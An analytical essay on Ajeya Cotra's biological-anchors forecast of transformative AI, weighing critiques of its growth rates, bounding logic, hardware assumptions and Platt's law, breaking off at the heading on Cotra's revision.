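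Cotra's original reasons for doubt apply here, and so does her allowance of two to five years for researchers to work out a design. Some of the progress in those years is probably this design work, so counting all of it again as algorithmic gain makes the date too early. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the double counting could amount to up to four years. At the slower rate Cotra assumed, it would have amounted to fewer orders of magnitude, so she had little reason to worry about it.

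Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism. But their scale covers far more than one task, and it accounts for 85% of the variation between models in METR's task time horizons. Since 2020, developers have also been improving general-purpose language models, which are much closer to a transformative model than an ImageNet classifier is. The case for a discount is weaker than when Cotra made it, though nobody can measure the right discount until a transformative model exists.

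A forecaster who still shares her doubts can apply the same discount to the newer measurement. She cut the number of doublings a year by a little under half, from 0.75 to about 0.4. The same cut reduces a threefold annual improvement to 1.8-fold. The worked example then gives 2036, six years later than without the discount but nine years earlier than the original date.

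## Whether the model gives a limit or a best guess

Correcting Cotra's growth rates matters most to someone who reads her date as a best guess. Karnofsky read it as a limit in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful, because it helped him estimate the date by which he would be surprised not to see transformative AI.

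He argues that by the time a company can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably have built it, either that way or more cheaply.

### The brute-force route

Karnofsky expects transformative AI to develop from narrow systems rather than from one enormous run of trial and error on long tasks. The narrow systems would first become useful and attract money, attention and training data. They would then gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them could automate enough of science to transform the economy. He contrasts Cotra's model, which leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, with climate models, which try to include every major influence on the temperature.

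Epoch AI makes the same case for using the model anyway. Training a single giant network is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes possible can serve as a "soft upper bound", meaning that the true date will probably be no later.

The argument has three premises:

- The brute-force route would work if someone paid for it.
- A cheaper route can only bring the date forward.
- Nothing except computation would hold up the brute-force route for long.

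Let A be the year when the brute-force route becomes affordable, D the extra years it takes to get the data, training environments and anything else it needs, and C the year when someone succeeds by a cheaper route. If brute force works at all, transformative AI arrives in year

T = min(A + D, C)

So T can't be later than A + D, however wrong a forecaster is about C. But Cotra's spreadsheet estimates A, which is a limit on T only if D is close to zero. Karnofsky admits that D may not be zero, but he expects people to overcome other obstacles, such as a lack of data, once computation is plentiful.

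If the model gives a latest date for transformative AI, it also gives a minimum probability that transformative AI arrives by any given year. For example, if there is a 46% chance that A falls by 2050, and D is zero, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 must be at least 46%. Karnofsky's own probabilities fall below this minimum.

| By the end of | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's spreadsheet |
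|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | 18% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | over 50% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% | almost 80% |

His probabilities for 2060 and 2100 are lower than the spreadsheet's, although the bounding argument implies they should be higher. This is partly because he made a deliberate adjustment. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, and on most topics he would take that to mean 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thinks such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof. That may be sensible, but it means that even he doesn't treat the model's output as a strict limit. He uses it, along with informal reasoning, to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

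Karnofsky's range for 2036 also has an upper limit, which the brute-force argument can't justify. A cheaper method could turn up in any year, so a latest possible date isn't evidence against an earlier one. He defends the upper limit on separate grounds. He thinks that long-horizon training would still be unaffordable in 2036, that 15 years may be too short to assemble the data and environments, and that nobody has a particular reason to expect a completely different method by then. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he accepts that the model gives people no positive reason to revise short timelines that they hold for reasons unrelated to biology.

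The defence is therefore aimed at people who expect transformative AI very late or never. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post valued the model for this purpose, because many well-read people assume that AI must at least match some biological quantity and that this is a very long way off. A careful estimate can show them that AI could match it sooner than they thought, and may not need to.

### An error with a known direction

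Yudkowsky argues that forecasters can't use the brute-force date as a median if they believe that methods needing less compute can only bring it forward. They would know in advance that the date is too late.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives the example of someone on the internet who calculated around 2006 that evolution had used about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky says he thought at the time that the figure was absurdly high. He had no idea that gradient descent would replace evolutionary search as the most efficient known way to find a mind, but he thought something would, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". Researchers look for the methods that need the least computation and will be ready soonest, and three decades gives them a lot of time to look.

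As an example of what they might find, he chose mixture-of-experts, a design that splits a network into parts and uses only some of them on each input. He didn't want to draw attention to anything promising, and he didn't expect this design to go anywhere. Developers have since adopted it widely, which contradicts his guess about the example but lends some support to his general point. Still, mixture-of-experts models are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so Cotra could fairly count the design as algorithmic progress.

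Yudkowsky suggested that people who insist on biological anchors watch the estimated compute requirement move between two of them, evolution's computation and a single brain's. He said gradient descent had moved it about ten orders of magnitude towards the brain's, and more knowledge should move it further. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already does this, since algorithmic progress shifts probability from the evolution anchor towards the lifetime anchor. But he thought the shift was too slow, because halving the requirement every two and a half years seemed to him to cover ordinary progress and leave out the important ideas that come along about once a decade.

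Yudkowsky raises the best objection to the directional argument in his own dialogue. His imaginary Open Philanthropy asks what Moravec would have concluded from the argument in 1988. Presumably he would have concluded that engineers would find a method that needed less computation than biology's, so AGI would come before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, and admits that as a teenager he reasoned in much the same way and wore a T-shirt reading "Singularity 2005".

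The argument fails when a forecaster leaves out a requirement larger than the ones counted, as Moravec did with training. Engineers may well reduce every requirement that was counted, but the forecast date can still be too early. In the formula, a large enough D cancels any reduction.

The imaginary Open Philanthropy then questions whether Yudkowsky is being consistent. If the brute-force route would work, its date is a soft upper bound, and he can call it too late. If the route might not work, the date isn't a bound, and he can't say whether it is too early or too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and splits his claim in two. He says that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and separately that his own view of AI implies Cotra's dates are too late. The second claim rests on his view of AI, not on a flaw in her model, so someone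 who doesn't share that view has no reason to accept it.

### How Cotra got a central estimate from a limit

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra acknowledging that if the big-model route is possible and she has dated it correctly, her probabilities "should be underestimates". She then lists considerations that push the other way, including much the same burden of proof that Karnofsky applies, and concludes that her output is a "rough central estimate". She admits to weighing a "large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in her head, which a more principled analysis would have handled one by one. As Astral Codex Ten summarised it in 2022, she first treats the single training run as an upper bound, then gives reasons to use it as a lower bound, and compromises.

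Some of Cotra's technical advisers disagreed with the compromise and still thought her probabilities were low. But she had one good reason not to correct for every route that needed less compute. Each anchor stood for a level of difficulty, and she assumed that many unknown paths besides the one she had written down might exist at that level. Her weights therefore already covered some of the alternatives, and correcting for those would have counted them twice.

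The compromise is coherent, since an estimate can have two errors that cancel. Whether they do cancel depends on numbers outside the spreadsheet. Let b be the chance that something other than computation still blocks the brute-force route in 2050, and c the chance that someone has succeeded by a cheaper route by then. If these are independent of each other and of the 46% chance that brute force is affordable, then

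P(TAI by 2050) = 1 − (1 − 0.46 × (1 − b)) × (1 − c)

| Chance that brute force is blocked (b) | Chance of a cheaper route (c) | Chance of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 46% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% |
| 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 40% | 10% | 35% |

If b and c are both 20%, the errors nearly cancel, as Cotra guessed. The other two pairs of values are about as easy to defend, but one moves the answer by 19 points and the other moves it by 11 in the opposite direction. In her report, Cotra worked extensively on the 46% but judged b and c only informally.

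Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, but she expected it to understate the chance for dates like 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to it. Correcting for both would make the probability curve steeper, lowering it for early dates and raising it for later ones. Her own estimate for 2036 was 15%, compared with the spreadsheet's 18%, which is consistent with this correction.

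Cotra can't treat the estimate as both a limit and a best guess. If it already allows for obstacles and for a burden of proof, it is no longer a limit, and a critic can reasonably ask why the median is where it is. Karnofsky wrote that the report's intended interpretation is along the same lines as his own. That is true of the report's first step, but Cotra's final reading was a best guess. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general readers, Karnofsky called the model the forecast he found most informative, and most of those readers would take a forecast to be a best guess.

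### Running the model backwards

Cotra's model represents better methods as a steady discount on what 2020 methods would need. Yudkowsky checked this idea against the past. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, then methods that are t years old should match a current result with 2^(t/2.5) times the computation. He thought this implied that:

- developers could match GPT-2 with about twice its computation, using the kinds of network that came before the transformer and no other technique invented after 2017;
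- programmers could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation, using only the technology of 2006.

Yudkowsky found both absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep. The next year, the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. A developer today would wonder why the team didn't train one larger model. Yudkowsky's answer is that nobody in 2007 had a standard way to get better results by using much more computation. On this account, the old methods couldn't do the job at all, rather than needing fifty times as much computation as the new ones.

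Cotra replied in the comments that he had tested something she didn't claim. Her requirement for a given year already allows for two to five years of design work by a large team with a nearly unlimited budget. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more.

That makes her claim more plausible but much harder to test. Starting in 2006, her imaginary team would have had five years, until a year before AlexNet, and far better computers, so it would have had time to discover much of deep learning. But nobody has measured how the requirement falls under this definition. The studies behind her halving time compare finished methods and don't measure what a well-funded team might have invented.

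Chess is a cleaner test because old programs still run. Another commenter compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, an engine from about twenty years later. With the newer algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. The computation needed halved every three and a half years, which is at the slow end of Cotra's range. The commenter found that software mattered far more for reaching the strength of 2015 engines, because the old algorithms basically couldn't reach it with any amount of computation.

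The two results differ because they compare old and new methods in opposite directions. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how little computation a new method needs to match an old result. Cotra's model depends on how much computation the methods of 2020 would need to match a result that nobody has achieved yet. The first number can be only 50 while the second is too large to have any practical meaning.

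Mark Xu, also commenting on Yudkowsky's post, offered a picture that fits both, in which each algorithm has a range where more computation helps, and returns fall steeply beyond it. New algorithms mostly widen that range, so progress can continue as computers improve. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that if 2020 methods stop benefiting from more computation before they reach transformative AI, the amount they require could be astronomical, and Cotra's estimate could not be usefully corrected by applying a steady discount to it. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy explicitly makes the opposite assumption, that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years to experiment.

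Yudkowsky's backtest is a good argument against assuming that the multiplier stays constant when methods change. How much it weakens the forecast depends on whether the networks of 2020 would soon stop benefiting from extra computation, as those of 2006 did, or would keep benefiting from much more of it.

### Where GPT was supposed to stop

In late 2021, before OpenAI had released a model called GPT-4, Yudkowsky suggested that a brain-sized GPT would level off at about GPT-4. He was guessing how good the next generation would be, and he put it "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level".

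If he was right, the first premise of the bounding defence fails. Raising Cotra's 10% for "none of these" to 50%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to 26%. Any further probability has to come from less compute-intensive or different routes, which the spreadsheet doesn't model.

Systems descended from GPT have since gone well past GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective concludes that the scaling laws have mostly held.

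Yudkowsky could fairly reply that nobody has tested the exact recipe he described, because reinforcement learning has been added. That reply defends his wording more than his objection, because the model can still give a limit as long as something affordable by the same date works, even if it isn't the exact recipe of 2021. Karnofsky had never relied on the exact architecture. If the evidence since 2022 reduces a 50% doubt about these networks to 17%, as in the earlier illustration, the chance by 2050 rises back to about 42%.

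Karnofsky's view of how often AI changes its basic methods has also held up better so far than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected big shifts within three decades, and wrote that if AGI arrived in 2040, its makers would be using a method that nobody at Open Philanthropy knew how to use. Karnofsky thought this was overconfident, because neural networks had been one of the main contenders throughout the field's history and the more frequent changes before 2012 probably reflected slower progress. By the end of 2026, leading developers were still using gradient descent to train large neural networks.

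### Whether reasoning models are a new method

The main candidate for a change of method is test-time computation, which a finished model uses while it answers. Cotra's requirement includes only the computation used in training. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a user can get a better result by letting the model run for longer.

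Alexander doesn't consider this the shift Yudkowsky predicted. In his retrospective, he calls it a "kink" in the trend for the length of tasks AI can do. He thinks it is probably too small to show up in a forecast that covers so many orders of magnitude, and that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring.

One writer on LessWrong answered that the shift to test-time computation is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky was talking about. GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, a much smaller step than between earlier generations, and much of the recent progress came from test-time computation instead. The writer agreed that the shift didn't feel as large as the move to transformers, but it changed how capability grows with computation, which was the relationship Cotra had relied on.

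Yudkowsky's post supports either reading. He wrote that AGI's makers would take "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", and reasoning models, which move computation from training to use, are a modest example. He also wrote that even improved mixture-of-experts techniques could upset Cotra's calculations if they more than halved costs every two years. Reasoning models easily meet that standard, but so would many other improvements, and Cotra's model can account for those by assuming faster algorithmic progress. His more distinctive prediction was that the approach itself would fail or be replaced, but reasoning models are large networks of the same kind with an extra stage of training.

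A commenter on the LessWrong reply accepted that test-time computation had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but doubted that it could change the long-run trend, because the cost of longer reasoning soon exceeds that of hiring a person. A developer pays for a larger training run once and spreads the cost over every user, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question.

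A model with 10^12 parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token it writes, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that costs about $2, much less than an hour of a skilled person's time. A thousand times as much reasoning costs about $2,000, which someone might pay for an important proof or a drug design, but not for most office work. The commenter is therefore right that test-time computation can't keep growing by orders of magnitude for ordinary tasks unless computation gets much cheaper, though it had more room to grow than the commenter's "soon" suggests.

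Two years of progress is also large enough to matter in Cotra's model. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Alexander cites, two years multiplies effective compute by about 114, which is worth about eight and a half years in the worked example. The newer measurements of algorithmic progress probably already include some of that gain, so a forecaster who uses them shouldn't add all of it again. The gain also happens only once unless developers keep finding others like it.

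Alexander credits the structure of Yudkowsky's argument, though he sees no new paradigm. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first is happening. If so, Yudkowsky was right that the brute-force date was too late, but mainly because deep learning got cheaper faster than Cotra assumed, which was not the cause he expected.

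## Whether the output only repeats the assumptions put in

A forecaster can get a date close to Cotra's with almost no biology. Suppose someone knows only that the training requirement lies within a range of 20 orders of magnitude, and considers each equally likely, at 5%. Every time effective compute grows tenfold, the chance that transformative AI is affordable then rises by five percentage points.

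If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the chance rises by 5 × log₁₀(g) points a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Points a year | Years to cross the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74-fold (worked example) | 0.24 | 1.2 | 83 |
| 2.4-fold (Cotra's trends from 2025) | 0.38 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 10.7-fold (Alexander's figure for actual growth) | 1.03 | 5.1 | 19 |

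Cotra's distribution is uneven, but an even one has nearly the same median. If we keep her 10% for "none of these" and spread the other 90% evenly across the orders of magnitude from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to 10^43, a little above the evolution anchor, each order of magnitude gets 4.5 percentage points and the median requirement is about 10^34 FLOP. That is the requirement in the worked example, which gives 2045. The median of Cotra's own distribution, with its six anchors, lies between 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP.

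The top of the range has to come from somewhere, though, and moving it changes the date a good deal.

| Top of the range (FLOP) | Points per order of magnitude | Median requirement (FLOP) | Year in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^38, the long-horizon median | 6 | 2 × 10^31 | 2034 |
| 10^43 | 4.5 | 10^34 | 2045 |
| 10^60, every molecule on Earth | 2.4 | 4 × 10^43 | 2085 |

So even in this crude version, biology contributes to the forecast by giving the forecaster a place to stop. A stopping place can also come from other sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", in which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used scaling laws for neural networks to put an upper bound on the requirement without biological reference points.

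### How much cheaper computing gets

In *on bio anchors*, nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report rests on one simple assumption about the price of computing. He changed how far that price falls in her model. Cotra expected conventional improvements to chips to make computing 144 times cheaper, and further advances to make it another 60,000 times cheaper. The table gives the chance of transformative AI by 2100 for smaller and larger improvements.

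| Total improvement in FLOP per dollar | Orders of magnitude | Chance of TAI by 2100 | Points per added order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% | |
| 144 × 6 | 2.9 | 52% | 6 |
| 144 × 600 | 4.9 | 66% | 7 |
| 144 × 60,000 (Cotra's forecast) | 6.9 | 78% | 6 |

nostalgebraist was startled that the model gave 34% even if computers never improved again. He put this down to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. But her budgets grow as well. The largest one rises from AlphaStar's $1 million to 1% of a much bigger economy, or about $2 trillion by 2100, and that alone is more than six orders of magnitude. The 34% is less strange once one counts the money, though a reader may well doubt that anybody would spend $2 trillion on a training run using the chips of 2020.

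The last column is close to what the even spread predicts. The main difference is that Cotra's distribution gives six or seven percentage points per order of magnitude instead of 4.5, because her anchors cluster towards the middle of the range.

Alexander never fully understood the objection. In Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, he describes nostalgebraist as calling the model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law (loosely, the long-running fall in the price of computing) continues. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date once they are granted. The comparison is poor because everyone agrees that a meteor is very unlikely, but people who know about chips disagree about how far prices can fall. The answer changes the forecast for 2100 by up to 44 points.

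The timing helps Cotra more. At her rate of a doubling every two and a half years, the conventional 144-fold improvement isn't reached until about 2038. Until then, it makes no difference whether the eventual limit is 144 or nine million times better than 2020. nostalgebraist's objection is therefore strong against the 78% probability by 2100, but has little bearing on the probability by 2036, which mattered more to Open Philanthropy.

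### A misread factor

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, discussed nostalgebraist's numbers in an appendix to *futurist predictions*, a post that grades the records of well-known futurists. He gave Ray Kurzweil a score of 7% and Michio Kaku 3%, and attributed the low scores to their habit of applying a few big ideas, such as Moore's law, to subjects they didn't know well. He thought Cotra's model used much the same technique with probabilities added.

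In his original version, Luu misread the 34% as the chance if computing became 144 times cheaper, when nostalgebraist had meant the chance with no improvement at all. On Luu's reading, a further sixfold improvement raised the chance from 34% to 52%, but the next ten-thousandfold improvement raised it only to 78%. He concluded that the model produced nonsense, which would have been right if he had read the numbers correctly.

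Paul Christiano pointed out the mistake in a comment. The step from 34% to 52% takes an 864-fold improvement, or about three orders of magnitude, and the step from 52% to 78% takes four. The increases of 18 and 26 points are roughly proportional to the orders of magnitude, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over 20 of them. Christiano disclosed that he is married to Cotra and might be biased. Another commenter agreed with him and had been disappointed by nostalgebraist's post.

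A reader called ESRogs passed the correction on to Luu, who amended the post and added a notice crediting him. Luu called his mistake "a fairly major error" that didn't affect his conclusion. He thought he had been lucky, because he had many errors to choose examples from and could substitute another.

In the amended appendix, Luu keeps the charge of nonsense but supports it differently. He now says that the output ranges from 34% to 88% depending on the price of computing, and that it stops at 88% even if unlimited computing is free. He thinks 88% is too pessimistic if computing is free and 34% is too optimistic if there is no improvement, though he admits that he hasn't thought about the question much. The output stops at 88% mostly because Cotra put 10% on "none of these", and cheaper computing doesn't reduce that 10%. The 10% is open to dispute, but it is a deliberate choice, not a sign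 that the model has broken down.

Luu's remaining argument is that someone who guesses 80% from intuition is at least honest about the uncertainty. When someone builds a large model whose answer depends on one number picked "out of thin air", the modelling makes Luu trust the answer less. He was right that the hardware forecast was weak, and Cotra had said so herself. But a bare guess of 80% would have given him nothing to check. Because Cotra built a model, he could identify the number he distrusted, and readers could work out how a different one would change the answer.

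Luu also objected to Karnofsky calling the evolution anchor "very conservative" when it gives about a 50% chance by 2100. He has the stronger argument here, because a forecast can be optimistic even if its compute requirement is set cautiously high. On Cotra's assumptions about prices and budgets, better algorithms would have to reduce the 10^41 FLOP requirement by a factor of about 50,000 to make training affordable in 2100. If chips improve by four orders of magnitude instead of seven, that factor rises to about 50 million.

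### What people knew about chips

Christiano disagreed that the hardware forecast had no basis. He argued that physics limits how good chips can get and ordinary extrapolation gives a reasonable lower figure, so a forecast could be wrong by at most about seven orders of magnitude. He considered that small compared with the uncertainty about training.

Matthew Barnett had criticised the same forecast more sympathetically, calling Cotra's draft the most useful and comprehensive report on AI timelines he had seen. He noted that the price of computing had recently been halving about every 3.5 years rather than every 2.5, which delays the date in the worked example from 2045 to 2049. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's conservative version already assumed 3.5 years and a limit only four orders of magnitude above present chips, and still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Barnett answered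 that this version's median fell exactly in 2100, so Karnofsky could say that every version pointed to transformative AI this century only "by the slimmest of margins".

Karnofsky and Barnett also disagreed about how slower hardware progress would affect the rest of the model. Karnofsky thought that if hardware improved more slowly than expected, developers would put more effort into software, so he opposed lowering the hardware forecast alone. Barnett agreed that the other forecasts should change too, but thought software progress might slow down, since researchers need hardware to test new algorithms. The spreadsheet doesn't link the two trends, so a user who holds either view has to change both by hand.

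In the discussion of Barnett's criticism, someone who works in the semiconductor industry makes a more alarming argument. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One large factory cost $17 billion in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, by around 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. To keep spending on factories at a steady share of the economy, the industry would have to slow down about sixfold, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.5 years to something like 20.

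Another commenter replied that newer factories also produce more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The first commenter answered that this stops helping once the world can afford less than one factory, because nobody can build a fiftieth of one. If FLOP per dollar took 20 years to double from 2020 onwards, the date in the worked example would move to 2064. No such slowdown has happened so far, and FLOP per dollar has grown at or above Cotra's rate in Epoch AI's newer figures.

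### Single values for the rates

Barnett's main complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* was that Cotra put a probability distribution on the compute requirement, spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but gave each growth trend a single value, so the final forecast left out her uncertainty about the trends. Marius Hobbhahn made the same criticism in 2022 and called the model overconfident. Alexander thinks distributions for the trends might have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and put more probability on very early dates.

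They are right about the method, but the effect on Cotra's forecast would probably have been modest. With an even spread and the worked example's growth, the chance after ten years is 12%. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, which hardly anyone expected in 2020, it is 51%. A forecaster who gave that faster growth a 10% probability would get a weighted average of 16%. The increase is small because the forecaster is already so uncertain about the requirement that uncertainty about growth adds little.

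Putting distributions on the rates matters more for someone who thinks they know the requirement. A person who was sure of 10^34 FLOP and used the single slow rate would say that transformative AI is unaffordable before 2045. Adding the 10% chance of fast growth would give a 10% chance by 2026. This is a good reason to put distributions on the rates in any model with a narrower estimate of the requirement than Cotra's. In her model, the central value was wrong, and putting a distribution around it would have corrected only a little of the error.

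People who tried the spreadsheet disagreed about how sensitive it is. In his 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander removed the genome anchor, gave the others 20% each, cut the maximum budget from 1% of the economy to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%. He also assumed faster progress in algorithms, with the requirement halving every year and a half, and slower progress in chips, with performance doubling every three and a half years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls such models fragile and warns that modest changes to their parameters can shift the date by decades.

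Alexander's test looks reassuring because his changes offset each other. In the worked example, combining a budget ten times smaller with his rates for chips and algorithms moves the date by only about a year, from 2045 to 2044. Most of Hobbhahn's changes shifted the date in one direction, and together they moved Cotra's median by 16 years. The model's output is stable when a user's errors happen to offset each other, but users can't count on that happening.

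### Christiano's account of the model

In the same comment that corrected Luu, Christiano explained what he thought drove the estimate. He said that the plausible effective horizon lengths for a brain-sized network give compute requirements spanning about the same range as that between the compute of a human lifetime and the compute of human evolution. A forecaster can then easily "squint" and get a broad distribution, with about 5% probability per order of magnitude of compute. At the growth in compute he expected, that came to a couple of percentage points a year.

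This is a reasonable defence of the width of the distribution. Two approaches give similar ranges, so neither range looks like an accident. But the approaches aren't independent, so some of the agreement was there from the start. The horizon estimates and the lifetime anchor both start from the brain's computing speed, and Cotra based her longest horizon on how long feedback takes in evolution.

Christiano also concedes most of what nostalgebraist wanted. If a rough look at the range is enough, then the choice between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter, or the exponent in the data formula, has little effect on the headline date. Cotra needed that detail to find out how wide the range was, but a reader who accepts the range can skip it.

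What is left of the model still constrains opinions about timelines. At Cotra's rates, effective compute grows by nearly eight orders of magnitude in the twenty years from 2025, which covers 38 percentage points of probability if the probability is spread evenly across the possible orders of magnitude. Someone who gives transformative AI a 1% chance over those twenty years has to believe that growth will stop, or that almost all the probability belongs on larger requirements. Someone who is sure it will arrive within five years has to put nearly all the probability on the next two orders of magnitude. Either person could be right, but each needs a reason beyond the fact that nobody knows how much computation transformative AI takes.

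Christiano thought the most plausible criticism was that people can simply look at current AI systems, judge how close they are to having transformative effects, and conclude that they aren't far off. He thought the next most plausible was that people can look at the same systems and conclude that they probably aren't close.

An even spread ignores what existing systems can do, and Cotra's model considers it only a little. One LessWrong commenter therefore complained that the model isn't Bayesian, meaning that it doesn't weight the anchors by how well each would have predicted the abilities of past systems. Cotra did make some comparisons with animals. She judged that AlphaStar used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Alexander didn't understand what standard she was using to compare them. A proper comparison would have needed tasks that both could attempt.

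### Thirty years away

Yudkowsky had a simpler explanation for Cotra's date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he cites a generalisation by the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra wrote in 2020 and got 2050. Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which adjustable parameters let her model land so exactly on the number that psychology demanded. (He later suggested that institutions also tend to get reports whose conclusions don't shock them.)

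Alexander showed how easy it is to arrive at such a date. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that people will have spaceships once their ships are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and the scientist's rough figure for the Moon is 350,000 metres, so ships have to double in length 10.8 times. If each doubling takes 18 years, spaceships arrive in 2052, which is Cotra's median. Alexander first estimated a doubling time of 15 years, which would have given 2020, but he rounded it up to 18.

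The agreement among forecasts made him uneasy too. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median of 2052, although they might have read her report. A survey of 352 AI experts, taken before the report, had a median of 2062 for AI that could outperform people at every task. The forecasts might agree because they are all roughly right, or because everyone adjusts their numbers until the answer sounds sensible.

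The evidence for Platt's law is mixed. Among famous forecasts, Hans Moravec's in 1988 and Ray Kurzweil's in 2001 were both for 22 years ahead. Vernor Vinge's in 1993 was for exactly thirty, but Vinge knew about the law and may have been joking. Barnett drew the thirty-year line through predictions collected by AI Impacts, a research group, and thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he argued that a real trend line would differ noticeably from Platt's and would imply a gap of more than thirty years for Cotra's forecast.

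Barnett then fitted an ordinary regression line and found that Karnofsky was right. But a few predictions of very distant dates can shift such a line a lot. When Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, the fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years out. Alexander was unsure whether the difference between 25 and Cotra's 32 was enough to clear her. He thought the average predicted date had moved later by about a year per year since 1960, but not obviously since 1980.

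Karnofsky added that the report left room for different estimates. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had based medians of 15 years or less on the same analysis.

Some of Platt's law would appear even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. With the even spread over 20 orders of magnitude, starting in 2020, and the worked example's growth, the median is 2062. If ten years pass and developers train models at each new scale without producing a transformative one, the forecaster rules out the 2.4 orders of magnitude they covered and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. The new median is 2067. The date therefore recedes by six months for every year that passes, which is half the rate in Platt's law.

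That arithmetic also shows how to tell a real estimate from a habit. If effective compute grows faster than expected, the median date from a model like Cotra's should move earlier, while someone who always says "thirty years" will keep saying it. Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another biological estimate of thirty years. According to Alexander, the dates in serious discussion by 2026 ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so for now Platt's law no longer holds.

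### Whether the extremes cancel

Cotra's highest and lowest anchors look strange to many readers. Alexander defends them by arguing that they cancel out, and he is right about the median. Removing both and rescaling the other weights leaves the median within the medium-horizon anchor. It lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2036 only slightly, from 18% to about 15% or 16%.

In a reply to Alexander's retrospective, a LessWrong writer argued that the appeal to cancellation missed the point. The writer imagined a government economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with one tail for the return of Christ and an opposite tail for aliens who share their technology. Hearing that the tails cancel would not reassure a prime minister, because the economist showed poor judgement by including them and also produced the middle of the forecast. The writer saw the nematodes in the evolution anchor as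 a similar warning, and thought Cotra should have taken the absurd result as a reason to throw out the calculation.

The writer admits that the comparison is hyperbolic. The economist's tails are events that nobody expects, whereas Cotra used the worms mainly to set an upper bound, which can be valid even if it is absurdly high. The criticism applies more strongly to how the bound is then used. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly below it, the forecast date depends on the number of worms counted, as the earlier table shows.

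The same writer explained when rough estimates can be trusted. Suppose someone multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two. Some will be too high and others too low, so the product is usually wrong by less than a factor of five. The writer, who had never bought a car or lived in the United States, tried this on the number of car dealerships there and got a tenth of the true figure of 60,000. Averaging several estimates also helps if they are noisy measurements of the same thing, such as two studies of how well malaria nets work. It fails when the person doesn't understand the inputs, because a single input can be wrong by any amount.

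The same reasoning applies to the three terms in Cotra's neural-network anchors. If the computing speed and the number of examples are each typically wrong by one order of magnitude and the horizon by three, the product is typically wrong by about 3.3 orders of magnitude, or 14 years in the worked example. Nearly all of that comes from the horizon, whose error is too large for the other two to offset, so more careful work on the brain's computing speed would hardly have narrowed the forecast.

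## Whether the critics changed anyone's forecast

Criticism of Cotra's 2020 forecast could have changed the output of her spreadsheet, her own opinion, or the decisions of people who relied on her. The output changes whenever someone edits the inputs (Alexander's edits gave a median of 2065 and Hobbhahn's gave 2036), so a change in it doesn't show whether anyone was persuaded. Cotra's opinion is easier to follow, because she revised it in 2022 and explained what had changed her mind.

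### Cotra's revision

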